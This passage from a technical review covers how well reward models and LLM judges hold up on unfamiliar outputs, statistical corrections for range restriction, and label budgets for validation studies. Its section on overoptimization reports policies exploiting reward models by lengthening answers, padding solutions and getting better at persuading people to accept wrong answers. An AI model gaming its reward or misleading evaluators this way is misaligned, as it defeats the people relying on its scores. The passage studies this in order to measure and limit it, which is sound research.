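Razin and colleagues also trained several Pythia and Llama models with four public reward models, whose scores on RewardBench, a popular benchmark, ranged from 65.4 to 90.9. Which reward model worked best depended on the policy. The reward model with the lowest benchmark score had the highest reward variance for every policy, and training with it raised the reward it assigned more than training with the others raised theirs. But because it was too inaccurate, the policies trained with it did not gain the most in gold score.

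None of this applies when a developer uses a reward model only to pick the best of several responses. The size of the gaps between scores then makes no difference, and a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

### What happens when the responses change

The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites two figures for the accuracy that reward models lose on unfamiliar responses, but the original studies measured something rather different in both cases. The first figure is a fall from 72.3% to 65.69%, and the second is a drop of up to 7% for implicit reward models when another model writes the responses.

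The fall from 72.3% comes from *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, in which LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tested a single reward model on pairs of summaries that people had compared. The model ordered 72.3% of the English pairs correctly, but its average accuracy fell to 65.69% when they machine-translated the summaries into French, Spanish and German. The survey attributes this fall to random word changes, which LeVine and colleagues tested separately. Translating only the texts to be summarised lowered accuracy less, to 70.29%.

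Apart from mistakes introduced by the translation, the summaries in each pair differed in quality as much as before. The drop therefore comes mostly from new errors by the reward model rather than from a narrower range of quality. But a translated summary is an odd substitute for one written by a different model, so 6.6 points is at best a rough guide to how large the drop would be with a different generator.

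The reward model also became overconfident. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy grew from 14.5 to 20.0 points when the summaries were translated. In the separate experiment with random word changes, accuracy fell faster than confidence at first, and confidence fell to match it only when the text was close to nonsense. Low confidence is therefore a poor warning sign for mildly unfamiliar outputs, which are what a new model is most likely to produce. LeVine and colleagues also tried using the size of the reward model's raw scores as a warning sign. Given one translated and one English example, this method would identify the translated one about 73% of the time.

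The 7% figure comes from *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024). An ordinary, or explicit, reward model is a language model with an extra layer that outputs a score. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy itself on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a separate reward model. Developers can still score a response by measuring how much more likely the trained policy is to write it than the original model was, so the trained policy is also an implicit reward model.

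Lin and colleagues trained explicit and implicit reward models on one dataset and tested them on five others, repeating this with three training datasets and three language models. On average, explicit reward models fell from 77% accuracy on familiar data to 66% on unfamiliar data, and implicit ones fell from 77% to 63%. The "up to 7%" therefore seems to be the largest gap between the two types, not the accuracy that implicit reward models lose on new responses, which is usually much bigger. The average gap is about 3 points, which matches the mean drop they report alongside the 7%.

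The losses of 11 and 14 points may not be due to the responses alone, because the datasets also differed in their prompts, in their difficulty, and in whether people or GPT-4 had labelled them. Comparing reward models on the same test set removes the difference in difficulty. The table does this for explicit reward models built on Google's Gemma-2B. Arena contains people's choices between two models' answers, and HH-RLHF contains people's choices between replies by Anthropic's Claude.

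| Training data | Accuracy on Arena | Accuracy on HH-RLHF | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | 74.1% | 54.2% | 66.2% |
| HH-RLHF | 67.4% | 70.4% | 63.9% |
| UltraFeedback | 74.4% | 58.0% | 77.7% |

On HH-RLHF, the reward model trained on Arena was 16 points less accurate than the one trained on HH-RLHF, and barely better than guessing. But on Arena, the reward model trained on UltraFeedback did as well as the one trained on Arena itself. UltraFeedback is about 15 times larger and has responses from many models, either of which might explain this.

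Lin and colleagues also ran a test that changed only the responses. They kept the UltraFeedback prompts, collected new responses from two versions of Llama 3 8B, and had GPT-4 label them using the original procedure. The implicit reward model was again less accurate than the explicit one, although both were trained on the same data.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that implicit reward models can generalize poorly to paraphrases because their scores depend on the probability of the exact words in a response. Training that raises the score of one response may therefore leave a paraphrase's score unchanged, or even lower it. An explicit reward model scores the language model's internal representation of the whole response, which can be similar for two responses that share a meaning but few words. Across six language models,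 explicit reward models mostly did better on paraphrased or translated responses, while implicit ones did as well or better on new subjects such as maths and code. An implicit reward model may therefore have particular trouble judging a model that expresses familiar content in a different style.

### Do benchmark scores predict the trained policy?

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) measured how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the quality of the policy it produces. They trained ten reward models on the same data, but reversed a different share of the preference labels for each. They treated each reward model in turn as the gold standard and the other nine as imperfect copies, which gave 90 pairings.

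For each pairing, the researchers optimised one policy against the copy and another against the gold standard, then compared the gains in gold score. If optimising against the gold standard raises the score from 2 to 6 and optimising against the copy raises it from 2 to 5, the copy achieves 75% of the gold standard's gain. The Spearman correlation between this share and the copy's accuracy on RewardBench was 0.75 when the policy picked the best of several responses, and 0.61 with PPO, a common reinforcement learning method. These correlations are fairly strong, but reward models with similar accuracy sometimes produced policies of quite different quality.

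Testing the reward models on the policy's own outputs did not consistently give better predictions, although it ought to. The correlation fell from 0.75 to 0.64 for picking the best response and rose only slightly, from 0.61 to 0.65, for PPO.

This seems to conflict with Razin and colleagues' finding about UltraFeedback pairs. The likely reason is that Wen and colleagues' ten reward models all learned from the same responses and differed only in how many labels were wrong. None had an advantage on any particular model's outputs, so testing them on the policy's outputs could reveal little. A developer choosing among reward models from different companies can't assume the same of them, because they learned from different responses.

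The quality of the responses in the test pairs mattered more than which model wrote them. For a policy that picked the best of several responses, accuracy on pairs of a middling and a poor response best predicted the policy's performance. For PPO, accuracy on pairs of a very good and a middling response was the best predictor. Wen and colleagues think this is because PPO optimises harder against the reward model, which then has to judge better responses correctly. The range on which a reward model needs validating therefore depends on how hard developers plan to optimise against it. Wen and colleagues also found that accuracy predicts performance better when the test set has more responses per prompt, even with the same labelling budget.

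Results for other benchmarks are mixed. Liu and colleagues report that RewardBench scores had rank correlations between −0.4 and 0.4 with how well reward models picked the best response. For RMB, a rival benchmark, the correlations ranged from 0 to 0.7, though RMB's own developers made the comparison. For ProcessBench, which tests whether a reward model can find the first mistake in a solution, the correlation was about 0.52. Preference Proxy Evaluations, another benchmark, looks for measures that take little compute and are closely related to the results of actual training with human feedback. The approach is sensible, but the relationship may not hold for a policy unlike the ones trained in that study.

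### How the range moves during training

Training changes which responses a reward model has to judge. At first this change is useful, because the policy produces more of the responses that the reward model correctly scores highly. As the policy improves, its mistakes may become harder to spot, as Zhou and colleagues found when verifiers checked stronger models. Eventually the policy may produce responses that the reward model scores far too highly.

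Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton described this in 2022 in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They let a large reward model stand in for human judgment, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and optimised policies against the smaller ones. The smaller reward model's score kept rising, while the large one's rose, levelled off and then fell. When the policy only picked the best of several responses, a simple formula fitted the gold score:

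gain in gold score = d × (α − β × d)

Here d, the square root of the KL divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = α / (2β) and is back to zero at twice that distance.

Random errors in the reward model wouldn't necessarily cause such a fall. Suppose the quality of a policy's responses to a prompt and the reward model's errors are both normally distributed, and the reward model's scores correlate with quality at 0.6. The best of four responses is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the policy's mean quality, and the best of 100 is 2.51 above. Choosing the response with the highest reward model score achieves 0.6 of this gain, which is 0.62 standard deviations with four responses and 1.50 with 100. The chosen response's score is misleadingly high, because 64% of its lead over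 the average score is error (one minus the square of 0.6), but its true quality still rises with the number of responses.

So if quality falls, the reward model's errors don't follow this pattern. Either a few of them are very large, or they get worse on the outputs the policy moves towards. We can learn little about either problem from accuracy on an ordinary sample of pairs. Wen and colleagues likewise worked out how accuracy should relate to overoptimization if scores and errors were normally distributed, and found that reward models with similar accuracy could behave quite differently.

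Later studies have identified some of the outputs that reward models overrate. Liu and colleagues' survey describes policies that made their answers longer or filled mathematical solutions with correct but unnecessary steps. It also cites evidence that training with human feedback can make a policy better at persuading people to accept wrong answers. If so, fresh human labels collected late in training may not reveal the problem, because they would be wrong too. Combining several reward models makes such exploitation harder but doesn't eliminate it.

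A reward model that judges unfamiliar outputs more accurately can produce a better policy, as Lin and colleagues found with Gemma-2B. In each of two rounds, the policy wrote eight responses to every prompt, and a reward model picked the best and the worst as a new training pair, so the reward model had to judge responses from a policy it had already changed. Before these rounds, the policy's answers beat GPT-4's 10.1% of the time in an automatic comparison that adjusts for length. This rose to 13.9% with an explicit reward model and 11.1% with an implicit one. Nearly all the improvement came in the first round.

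### Choosing among responses to one prompt

The range of outputs is usually narrowest when a grader chooses among several responses to the same prompt. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, studied this with 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena and four responses to each. Three responses came from Llama-3.3-70B, one of them under different instructions, and the fourth came from a larger Llama model. GPT-5 scored each response separately on a scale from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared these scores with the dataset's reference scores.

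Across all 20,000 responses, the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores. But choosing the response the judge scored highest for each prompt achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect choices would have achieved. The judge picked the best response 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice.

The correlation of 0.47 comes mostly from differences between prompts. Some prompts get better responses than others from every model, and the judge's scores reflect this. Differences between prompts account for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. The rest comes from differences among the four responses to each prompt, and only these matter for choosing among the responses. Within prompts, the correlation was 0.27.

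The overall correlation is the sum of two parts:

overall correlation = (between-prompt correlation × √(0.74 × 0.81)) + (within-prompt correlation × √(0.26 × 0.19))

The within-prompt part is 0.27 × 0.22, or about 0.06. The other 0.41 comes from differences between prompts. A judge that gave all four responses to a prompt the average of GPT-5's scores for them would be useless for choosing among them, but its overall correlation would be about 0.48, slightly higher than GPT-5's own. Such a judge resembles the earlier hypothetical metric that measures only how hard a question is. Agrawal and colleagues avoided this problem by calculating correlations separately for each source text.

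The within-prompt correlation of 0.27 is no lower than the narrower range would lead us to expect, since the range-restriction formula predicts 0.23 from the overall correlation of 0.47. The match is partly luck, though. The formula assumes that the judge responds equally to quality everywhere, but Landesberg's figures imply that when reference scores differ by 10 points, the judge's scores differ by about 2.9 points on average between prompts and only 1.8 within them. The judge's errors are also smaller within prompts, which roughly offsets the weaker response.

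Landesberg also had a fifth, deliberately bad response to each prompt. Including it raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and the share of the possible gain from 21% to 67%, although the judge was no better at telling the other four apart. This effect, called range enhancement, can greatly inflate even a measure based on actual choices if one of the options is terrible.

Landesberg also tested five other judges on a sample of 500 prompts, and three of them did clearly better than GPT-5.

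| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

For every judge, the share of the possible gain is close to the within-prompt correlation, as the calculation with normally distributed errors predicts. The overall correlation is higher for every judge, so it overstates how well each one chooses among responses. GPT-5.2's results suggest that the responses differed in ways a judge can detect, although the reference scores are only a proxy for quality.

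GPT-5's weak result was partly due to how it gave its scores. It used only about 20 values, so two thirds of the pairs were tied. When Landesberg showed it 7,000 pairs and asked which response was better, ties fell from 60% to 4%, and the share of the possible gain it achieved rose from 21% to 61%. GPT-5 usually chose the better response in pairs it had scored equally but whose reference scores differed. But in a stricter test, which used four responses and accounted for the cost of all the comparisons, direct comparison did worse than scoring each response separately.

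The four responses in the main study came from more than one model, but developers often choose among several responses from the same model. Landesberg tested that kind of selection in a pilot with 24 prompts. The overall correlation was 0.70, but the judge achieved only 2.2% of the possible gain and picked the best of four responses 27.4% of the time. With so few prompts, the true figures could be considerably better or worse.

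## Can a validity estimate from a narrow range be corrected?

A team can correct a correlation from a narrow range if it knows how much wider the target range is, and if the grader's errors are the same size throughout. Psychologists who study hiring tests disagree about the first condition, and the second often fails for automated graders. When the second fails, the team needs gold labels from the target range. A judge can reduce the number of labels needed, but a judge that is no better than the model it grades usually reduces it by no more than half.

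### Correcting a correlation

Karl Pearson published corrections for range restriction in 1903, and psychologists now refer to the common ones by the case numbers in Robert Thorndike's 1949 textbook *Personnel Selection*. Case II is for direct selection, where the team picked outputs on one of the two variables it is correlating:

corrected correlation = rU / √(1 + r²(U² − 1))

Here r is the correlation in the narrow set. U is the standard deviation in the target range divided by the standard deviation in the narrow set, for the variable the team selected on. (It is one divided by the u of the earlier formula.)

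The judge from the earlier example had a correlation of 0.555 on answers with half the usual spread of quality. With U = 2, the formula recovers the original 0.80. If the team wrongly assumes the target range is three times as wide as the narrow set, it gets 0.89, and it can't detect the mistake from the narrow set alone.

Sampling error remains after the correction. If the 0.555 comes from 50 labelled answers, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.33 to 0.72. Even if U is exactly right, the corrected interval runs from 0.57 to 0.90.

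Noise in the gold labels needs a separate correction, which divides the correlation by the square root of the labels' reliability. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, advise making this correction before the one for range, because the reliability usually comes from the narrow set too. Suppose the experts' labels have a reliability of 0.90 in the target range and 0.69 in the narrow set. The judge's correlation with these labels in the narrow set would be 0.46. Dividing by √0.69 gives 0.555, and correcting for range with U = 2 then gives 0.80. Using the target range's reliability of 0.90 instead would give 0.74.

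### Correcting for indirect selection

If the team picked outputs on a third variable, it can use Case III:

corrected correlation = (r + ab(U² − 1)) / √((1 + a²(U² − 1)) × (1 + b²(U² − 1)))

U now describes the spread of the third variable. In the narrow set, a is that variable's correlation with the grader's scores, and b is its correlation with the gold labels.

In the earlier example of two equally good metrics, the team kept the top half of outputs by the first metric's score. This cut the spread of that score to 60% of its original value, so U is 1.67. Among the remaining outputs, gold quality had a correlation of 0.72 with the second metric and 0.62 with the first, and the two metrics had a correlation of 0.45 with each other. Case III gives the correct value of 0.80 for the second metric's correlation with gold quality across all outputs. Case II would give 0.86, because it assumes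 the team filtered directly on the second metric.

Case III works well here because the team has the first metric's score for every output, including those it discarded. But a team that validated its judge on three frontier models selected outputs by which model generated them, not by a score.

A more recent method, Case IV, doesn't need the selection variable. It needs the ratio of the two standard deviations of the test scores, and the test's reliability. The idea is that selection narrows the real differences between people but leaves the random noise in their scores alone, so the scores narrow less than the real differences do. Sackett and colleagues give the relationship:

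(ratio for scores)² = reliability × (ratio for real differences)² + 1 − reliability

The same thing happens with a judge. When the spread of quality halved in the example, the standard deviation of the judge's scores fell only from 2.5 to 1.80, a ratio of 0.72. Using this ratio in Case II would give a corrected correlation of 0.68 instead of 0.80. With a reliability of 0.64, the relationship above gives the true ratio of 0.5.

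Every departure from gold quality has to count as noise in that reliability. Comparing the judge's scores from two runs would miss any error it makes both times.

### The dispute over hiring tests

In 1998 Frank Schmidt and John Hunter published an influential summary of how well different hiring methods predict job performance. In 2022 Sackett and colleagues argued that many of the underlying corrections had used values of U from unsuitable studies, so the validity of many methods was 0.10 to 0.20 lower than psychologists had believed.

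| Hiring method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Work sample tests | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Cognitive ability tests | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Structured interviews | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Job knowledge tests | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Unstructured interviews | 0.38 | 0.19 |

(Newer data explain some of these changes.)

Some validation studies test job applicants and follow up those who are hired, while others test current employees. Only the applicant studies can measure the spread of scores among applicants, which is needed to calculate U. But about 80% of studies test current employees, and employers almost never used the test in question to hire them. Their scores are restricted only indirectly, which Sackett and colleagues calculate usually has little effect. Researchers nevertheless applied the average U from the applicant studies to all the studies.

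A 2003 analysis of cognitive ability tests in Europe found an average observed correlation of 0.29. Correcting for unreliable performance ratings raised this to 0.40, and correcting for range restriction with a U of 1.61 raised it to 0.62. But 78% of the studies had tested current employees, so Sackett and colleagues would make only the first correction and report 0.40.

They also object to the sources of some of the values. Researchers sometimes inferred U from the share of applicants hired, which assumes the employer selected on the test alone. At 174 American colleges, the actual U for SAT scores averaged 1.2, while the colleges' average offer rate of 62% would imply 1.54. An analysis of job knowledge tests took its U from made-up numbers that an earlier paper had used to illustrate a method.

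Oh, Le and Roth (2023) replied in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation* that indirect selection can narrow the range a good deal. They think it plausible that the original basis for hiring sometimes correlates with the new test at 0.90, and they cite several studies in which hiring 30% of applicants or fewer was not extreme. They also argue that Case IV made the restriction look milder than it was.

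Oh, Mendoza and Le (2023), in *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, add that the degree of restriction depends on the test. On average, the spread of scores among employees is about 90% of the spread among applicants for personality tests, but about 70% for cognitive ability tests. They see no convincing evidence that the two kinds of study differ in restriction, and note that the observed correlations are about the same in both. This evidence is only indirect, since applicants and employees may also differ in how hard they try on a test. When the applicants' spread is unknown, Oh and colleagues would use the spread among applicants nationally, reduced by about 10%, rather than make no correction.

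The choice matters quite a lot, because the Case II formula raises a correlation of 0.40 to 0.53 if the employees' spread is 0.70 of the applicants', but only to 0.44 if it is 0.90.

Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2023), in *Correcting for range restriction in meta-analysis*, replied that they support correction whenever the necessary information exists, and that the severe restriction their critics describe is uncommon. Both sides accept the formulas but disagree about the applicants' spread in studies that never measured it, which the formulas can't determine. When there is no good estimate of U, Sackett and colleagues advise reporting the uncorrected figure and saying that it is probably too low.

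### What carries over to graders

A team that borrows U from another benchmark, or guesses it from the share of models it left out, risks the same overcorrection. Indirect selection could also narrow the range more for graders than for hiring tests. Sackett and colleagues could find no correlation above about 0.50 between different types of hiring test. Two automatic metrics are more like two versions of the same test, since both are meant to measure the quality of the same text. Keeping the top half on one metric leaves the other with 83% of its spread if the two correlate at 0.7, and 69% if they correlate at 0.9.

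In another respect, the correction is easier for graders than for hiring tests. A developer can often sample outputs from every generator in the target range and have the judge score them all, whereas an employer can't go back and test the applicants of ten years ago. Suppose the judge's scores on these outputs have a standard deviation of 2.5, and its errors in the narrow set had a standard deviation of 1.5. Subtracting variances gives 6.25 − 2.25 = 4, so gold quality has a standard deviation of 2 in the target range. This gives U = 2 and a corrected correlation of 0.80 without any new labels.

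But this depends on the judge's errors staying the same size. If the standard deviation were only 1.5 for gold quality and 2 for the judge's errors, the judge's scores would also have a standard deviation of 2.5. The true correlation would then be 0.60, but the team would still calculate 0.80. The team could not distinguish the two cases using unlabelled outputs, however many it collected. Both Zhou and colleagues and Thakur and colleagues found that graders' errors do change from one generator to another.

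The team could label a random sample of target outputs to measure the spread of gold quality. With 50 labels, though, the estimated standard deviation could be off by about 20% either way, which alone would put the corrected correlation anywhere from 0.73 to 0.85. And a team with 50 labels from the target range can calculate the judge's correlation on them without assuming anything about its errors. The correction is most useful when the team can't get new labels, or as a rough check on whether a low correlation justifies discarding a judge.

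### Correcting a pass rate

When a grader marks outputs as correct or incorrect, the team usually wants to know a model's true pass rate. The grader accepts some correct outputs and some incorrect ones, so its acceptance rate is

observed rate = TPR × true rate + (1 − TNR) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It fails if TPR + TNR = 1, because the grader then accepts correct and incorrect outputs equally often. *Noisy but Valid* (2026), which uses an imperfect judge to certify that a model is reliable enough, excludes this case because the judge's verdicts would carry no information.

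In the earlier comparison of a 50% model with a 60% model, the verifier accepted 63.5% of the weaker model's answers. Its TPR was 0.95 and its TNR on that model was 0.68, so the corrected rate is (0.635 + 0.68 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.68 − 1) = 0.315 / 0.63 = 50%, which matches the model's true accuracy. Using the stronger model's TNR of 0.17 instead gives −0.195 / 0.12, or about −163%, which is impossible. Correcting the stronger model's rate with the weaker model's TNR is a harder mistake to notice, because the result in the earlier example was a plausible 92% instead of the true 60%.

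Even the right error rates don't help much if they are estimated from a small sample. The correction divides by TPR + TNR − 1, which is only 0.12 for the stronger model, so small errors in TPR or TNR become large errors in the corrected rate. If the team measured a TNR of 0.20 instead of 0.17, the corrected rate would be 68% instead of 60%. At 0.14, it would be 47%.

Suppose experts label 100 of the stronger model's answers and the team uses those labels to estimate both of the verifier's error rates. The corrected pass rate then has a standard error of roughly 24 percentage points. If the team instead reported the share of those 100 answers that experts marked correct, the standard error would be about 5 points. For the weaker model, the two figures are about 6 and 5 points, so the corrected rate is still no more precise than an estimate from the expert labels alone.

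The correction is worthwhile when a team already has precise error rates from a large earlier study, though those rates can be wrong for a different range of outputs.

### Adding gold labels from the target range

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) combines a few gold labels with many automatic scores without assuming anything about the grader's errors. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in 2023, and for estimating a model's average score it is equivalent to a method that Arun Chaganty and colleagues had proposed in 2018. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, give the estimate as

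average grader score on unlabelled outputs + average (gold label − grader score) on labelled outputs

The second term measures how much the grader overrates or underrates this model. Suppose the verifier accepts 90.2% of 10,000 answers from the stronger model. Experts label another 100 answers chosen at random and mark 63 correct. The verifier accepts 91 of the same 100, so its acceptance rate on this sample is 28 points too high, and the estimate is 90.2 − 28 = 62.2%.

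The estimate is right on average whatever mistakes the verifier makes, as long as the labelled outputs are a random sample of those the team wants to know about. Dorner and colleagues point out that a team has to estimate the bias separately for each model, so labels on frontier models' outputs can't correct a small model's score.

The basic version of PPI can give a less precise estimate than the 100 gold labels alone. For the stronger model, its variance is about 13% higher because the verifier's mistakes add more noise than its verdicts remove. A refined version takes a weighted average of the PPI estimate and the plain average of the gold labels. With the best possible weight, its variance is never higher than that of the gold labels alone. In the example, the best weight for PPI is about 0.68 for the weaker model and 0.33 for the stronger one.

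The benefit depends on ρ, the correlation between the grader's verdicts and the gold labels for the model in question. With unlimited unlabelled outputs, PPI is worth multiplying the number of gold labels by

1 / (1 − ρ²)

For the weaker model, ρ² is 0.43, so 100 labels with the verifier are as informative as about 175 without it. For the stronger model, ρ² is 0.04, so the verifier raises the equivalent number to only about 104.

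### How many labels a judge can save

Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method can beat this multiplier if the scores are pass-or-fail, the labelled outputs are a random sample, and the method treats the judge as a black box. Their main theorem, which addresses the evaluation of frontier models, assumes that the judge agrees with the gold labels at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model is right. In that case ρ² is at most 0.5, so the judge can at best double the effective number of gold labels.

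Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 answers right and the judge makes ten mistakes in marking them. At best, the judge rejects all ten wrong answers and ten correct ones. Then only half of its rejections are real failures, ρ² is 0.44, and each gold label is worth 1.8 without the judge. If some of its ten mistakes are accepting wrong answers, ρ² is lower. The judge makes as many mistakes as the model, so its mistakes easily obscure the failures the team is trying to count.

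High agreement doesn't remove the limit. If 90% of a model's answers are correct and a judge accepts 90% of answers at random, it agrees with the gold labels 82% of the time and estimates the pass rate perfectly. But its verdicts are uncorrelated with the labels, so they don't reduce the number of gold labels needed. High agreement also doesn't ensure that the judge's uncorrected scores rank models correctly. If the judge agrees with the gold labels 90% of the time for every model, its bias on each model could be anywhere from −10 to +10 points, so the ranking is certain only for models more than 20 points apart.

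Dorner and colleagues also describe a case in which the uncorrected ranking is fully reversed. Suppose a judge answers two-option questions itself and uses its answers as the key. If every evaluated model correctly answers all the questions the judge does, plus some the judge gets wrong, each extra correct answer counts as a mistake, and the best model comes last. In a more realistic test on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many subjects, they ranked the ten leading models of July 2024 using the answers of Llama 3 70B, which gets 79% of the questions right, as the key. The ranking was badly scrambled, though not fully reversed.

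They used several leading models as judges on MMLU to see how many labels real judges could save. The multiplier stayed below two, often well below, except when these judges marked the much weaker Llama 2 7B. They also tested GPT-4 as a judge on MT-Bench, where experts had compared the answers of six chatbots. The multiplier came close to two for some chatbots but never reached it.

A judge that gives probabilities instead of verdicts does somewhat better. On MMLU, the multiplier rose when the judge, Llama 3.1 405B, gave the probability it assigned to each model's answer. The multiplier stayed below two for Claude 3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, but went slightly above two for Llama 3 70B, which is about 5% less accurate than the judge.

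The theorem's limit applies to a judge that makes at least as many mistakes as the model, and it rises to four if the judge makes half as many. But even a weaker model may judge a stronger one accurately when judging is much easier than answering, for instance when the judge has a reference answer. In the MMLU experiment, judging was no easier than answering, because the judges had to answer the questions themselves.

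These models are now old, but the limit depends on how good the judge is relative to the model it grades, so better judges don't remove it if the models improve too. For the same reason, a strong judge saves more labels on weak models than on frontier ones. A team that validated its judge only on strong outputs may therefore need relatively few new labels to evaluate a small model, provided the judge catches most of that model's mistakes.

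### Putting bounds on the grader's error rates

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that reduces noise but adds a little bias. It finds the pass rate, TPR and TNR that together make the labelled and unlabelled data most probable. With few labels, the best-fitting error rates may be implausible, so the method keeps TPR and TNR within bounds.

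The method sets the bounds from the gold labels. If experts mark 40 of the stronger model's answers wrong and the verifier rejects 7 of those, a 75% credible interval for the verifier's true negative rate runs from about 12% to 26%, and the method excludes values outside that range. More labels make the interval narrower.

Shen and colleagues also have a version for graders that are more accurate on some outputs than on others. It divides the outputs into strata, estimates the pass rate and error rates separately in each, and averages the results. They stratified by the judge's confidence. A team could also treat each generator as a stratum, but it would then need gold labels for every generator.

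They tested the method by estimating how often a small model misclassified toxic comments and how often Alpaca-7B gave unsafe responses. Compared with PPI and similar methods, the basic version lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9%, roughly the same as adding 10% more labels. The stratified version lowered it by up to about 23% on the first task and by more than 30% on the second. A 30% reduction is equivalent to adding about 43% more labels. The gains were largest when labels were scarce.

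If the bounds are wrong, collecting more data doesn't remove the bias. The method can therefore be more accurate than an unbiased one when data are scarce, but less accurate when they are plentiful. Shen and colleagues prove this for fixed error rates, though not for the intervals they use in practice. They also show that when failures are rare, the rate at which the judge rejects good outputs matters most. If a model fails 5% of the time, a small error in the assumed TPR causes 19 times as much bias as an equal error in the assumed TNR.

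Their analysis also shows that if a grader's error rates were known exactly, the limit of two would no longer apply, because every additional output the grader scored would make the estimate more precise. With 10,000 further answers marked only by the verifier, 100 gold labels would be as informative as about 490 for the stronger model, instead of 104, and about 4,400 for the weaker model, instead of 174.

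Shen and colleagues suggest transferring error rates between tasks as future work. Transferring them from a model that already has plenty of labels to one of different strength could give a badly wrong estimate. Suppose a team evaluates the weaker model with 100 gold labels and 10,000 unlabelled answers, but takes its bounds from the stronger model. Those bounds exclude the weaker model's true TNR of 0.68, so the method can account for the verifier's many rejections only by treating nearly all the answers as wrong. The estimated pass rate would be about 5%, although half of the 100 labelled answers are correct.

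## Which outputs should a validation study label, and what should it report?

A validation study should label outputs from several generators of different strength, with enough wrong answers from each to measure the grader's true negative rate (TNR), and should report the results for each generator separately. Strong generators require more labels because they give fewer wrong answers. If a model is right 90% of the time, a team needs about 2,000 labelled answers to measure a TNR near 0.7 to within about 6 percentage points.

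### Choosing the outputs

The team should list the models it expects to grade, then sample outputs from each, or from similar models if some don't exist yet. It should aim for a similar number of outputs from each model in equal-width quality bands, such as 0–2, 2–4 and so on up to 10. If two models each have 30 answers that experts score between 4 and 6, the team can compare the judge's errors on answers of similar quality. This lets it tell whether the judge's errors differ because the judge grades the models differently or because the samples differ in quality.

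Teams don't know an answer's band until an expert scores it, so they often use the judge's verdict to choose which answers to label. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026) does this to check a judge that marks answers about medical images. Its sample has 200 answers, 20 from each of five models on each of two benchmarks, and the judge had marked half of them correct. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) uses a similar design for 100 workflows that four models built from written requests. The annotators knew neither the judge's verdict nor which model had produced each workflow.

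Labeling equal numbers of accepted and rejected outputs keeps kappa from dropping sharply when nearly all outputs pass, but the team then has to weight the labels to recover the error rates. In the earlier example with 100 accepted and 100 rejected outputs, the judge had accepted 840 of 1,000, so each labeled accepted output represents 8.4 outputs and each labeled rejected one represents 1.6. These weights lower the measured TNR from 0.92 to the true value of 0.70.

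Balancing doesn't make the TNR any more precise, though. The estimate depends mostly on how many wrong outputs the judge accepted, and the experts will find only three or four of those among 100 accepted outputs. The margin of error is about ±0.22, slightly worse than the ±0.20 from labelling 200 randomly chosen outputs.

Teams also need weights if they oversample cases on which two graders disagree. In *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026), one annotator labelled 60 outputs on which a judge and an automatic metric had disagreed and 40 on which they had agreed. The annotator sided with the judge on 39 of the 60 and 39 of the 40. According to the paper, the resulting 78% doesn't estimate overall agreement with the judge, because the sample contains too many disagreements. If the judge and the metric agreed on 80% of all outputs, the weighted figure would be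 91%.

The same paper illustrates why a team should keep every output from at least one model for the final test. On one set of questions, the judge and the metric agreed on 80% of outputs from a base model but only 58% of outputs from a model trained with direct preference optimization. Teams usually adjust a judge's prompt or pass mark until its verdicts match their labels. If they then test the judge only on new answers from the same models, they won't learn whether the adjustments work for other models.

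A team can't reliably predict a judge's TNR on a new generator from its TNR on a few others, however many outputs the team labels. Suppose the TNR varies between generators with a standard deviation of 0.15, which is small compared with the gap between 0.68 and 0.17 that Zhou and colleagues found. With three generators and unlimited labels, the 95% prediction interval for a fourth would be about ±0.75, which excludes almost no possible value. With ten generators, it would still be about ±0.36. For an important new model, the team should measure the TNR directly.

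The sample should also include the kinds of failure the grader will score in use, such as truncated answers, replies in the wrong language and endless repetition. The simplest way to include them is to draw the sample before any filter removes them. If they are rare, the team can add some and report the results on them separately.

Software can produce some of these cases. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes a RAND Corporation tool that rewrites answers to test a judge. The verdict should change when a rewrite makes an answer break the marking criteria, but not when it alters only the layout, wording or length. In the paper's experiments, layout changes often affected judges' verdicts more than paraphrases did, which is a concern for anyone grading early checkpoints with broken formatting.

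Generated cases need human review. For one benchmark of AI agents' actions, reviewers had to edit 14 of the 16 records that a tool had altered to break the rules. Most of the tests used only ten examples. If a judge passes eight of ten, the 95% interval for its true pass rate runs from 49% to 94%.

### How many labels

The TNR depends only on wrong outputs, so their number determines its precision:

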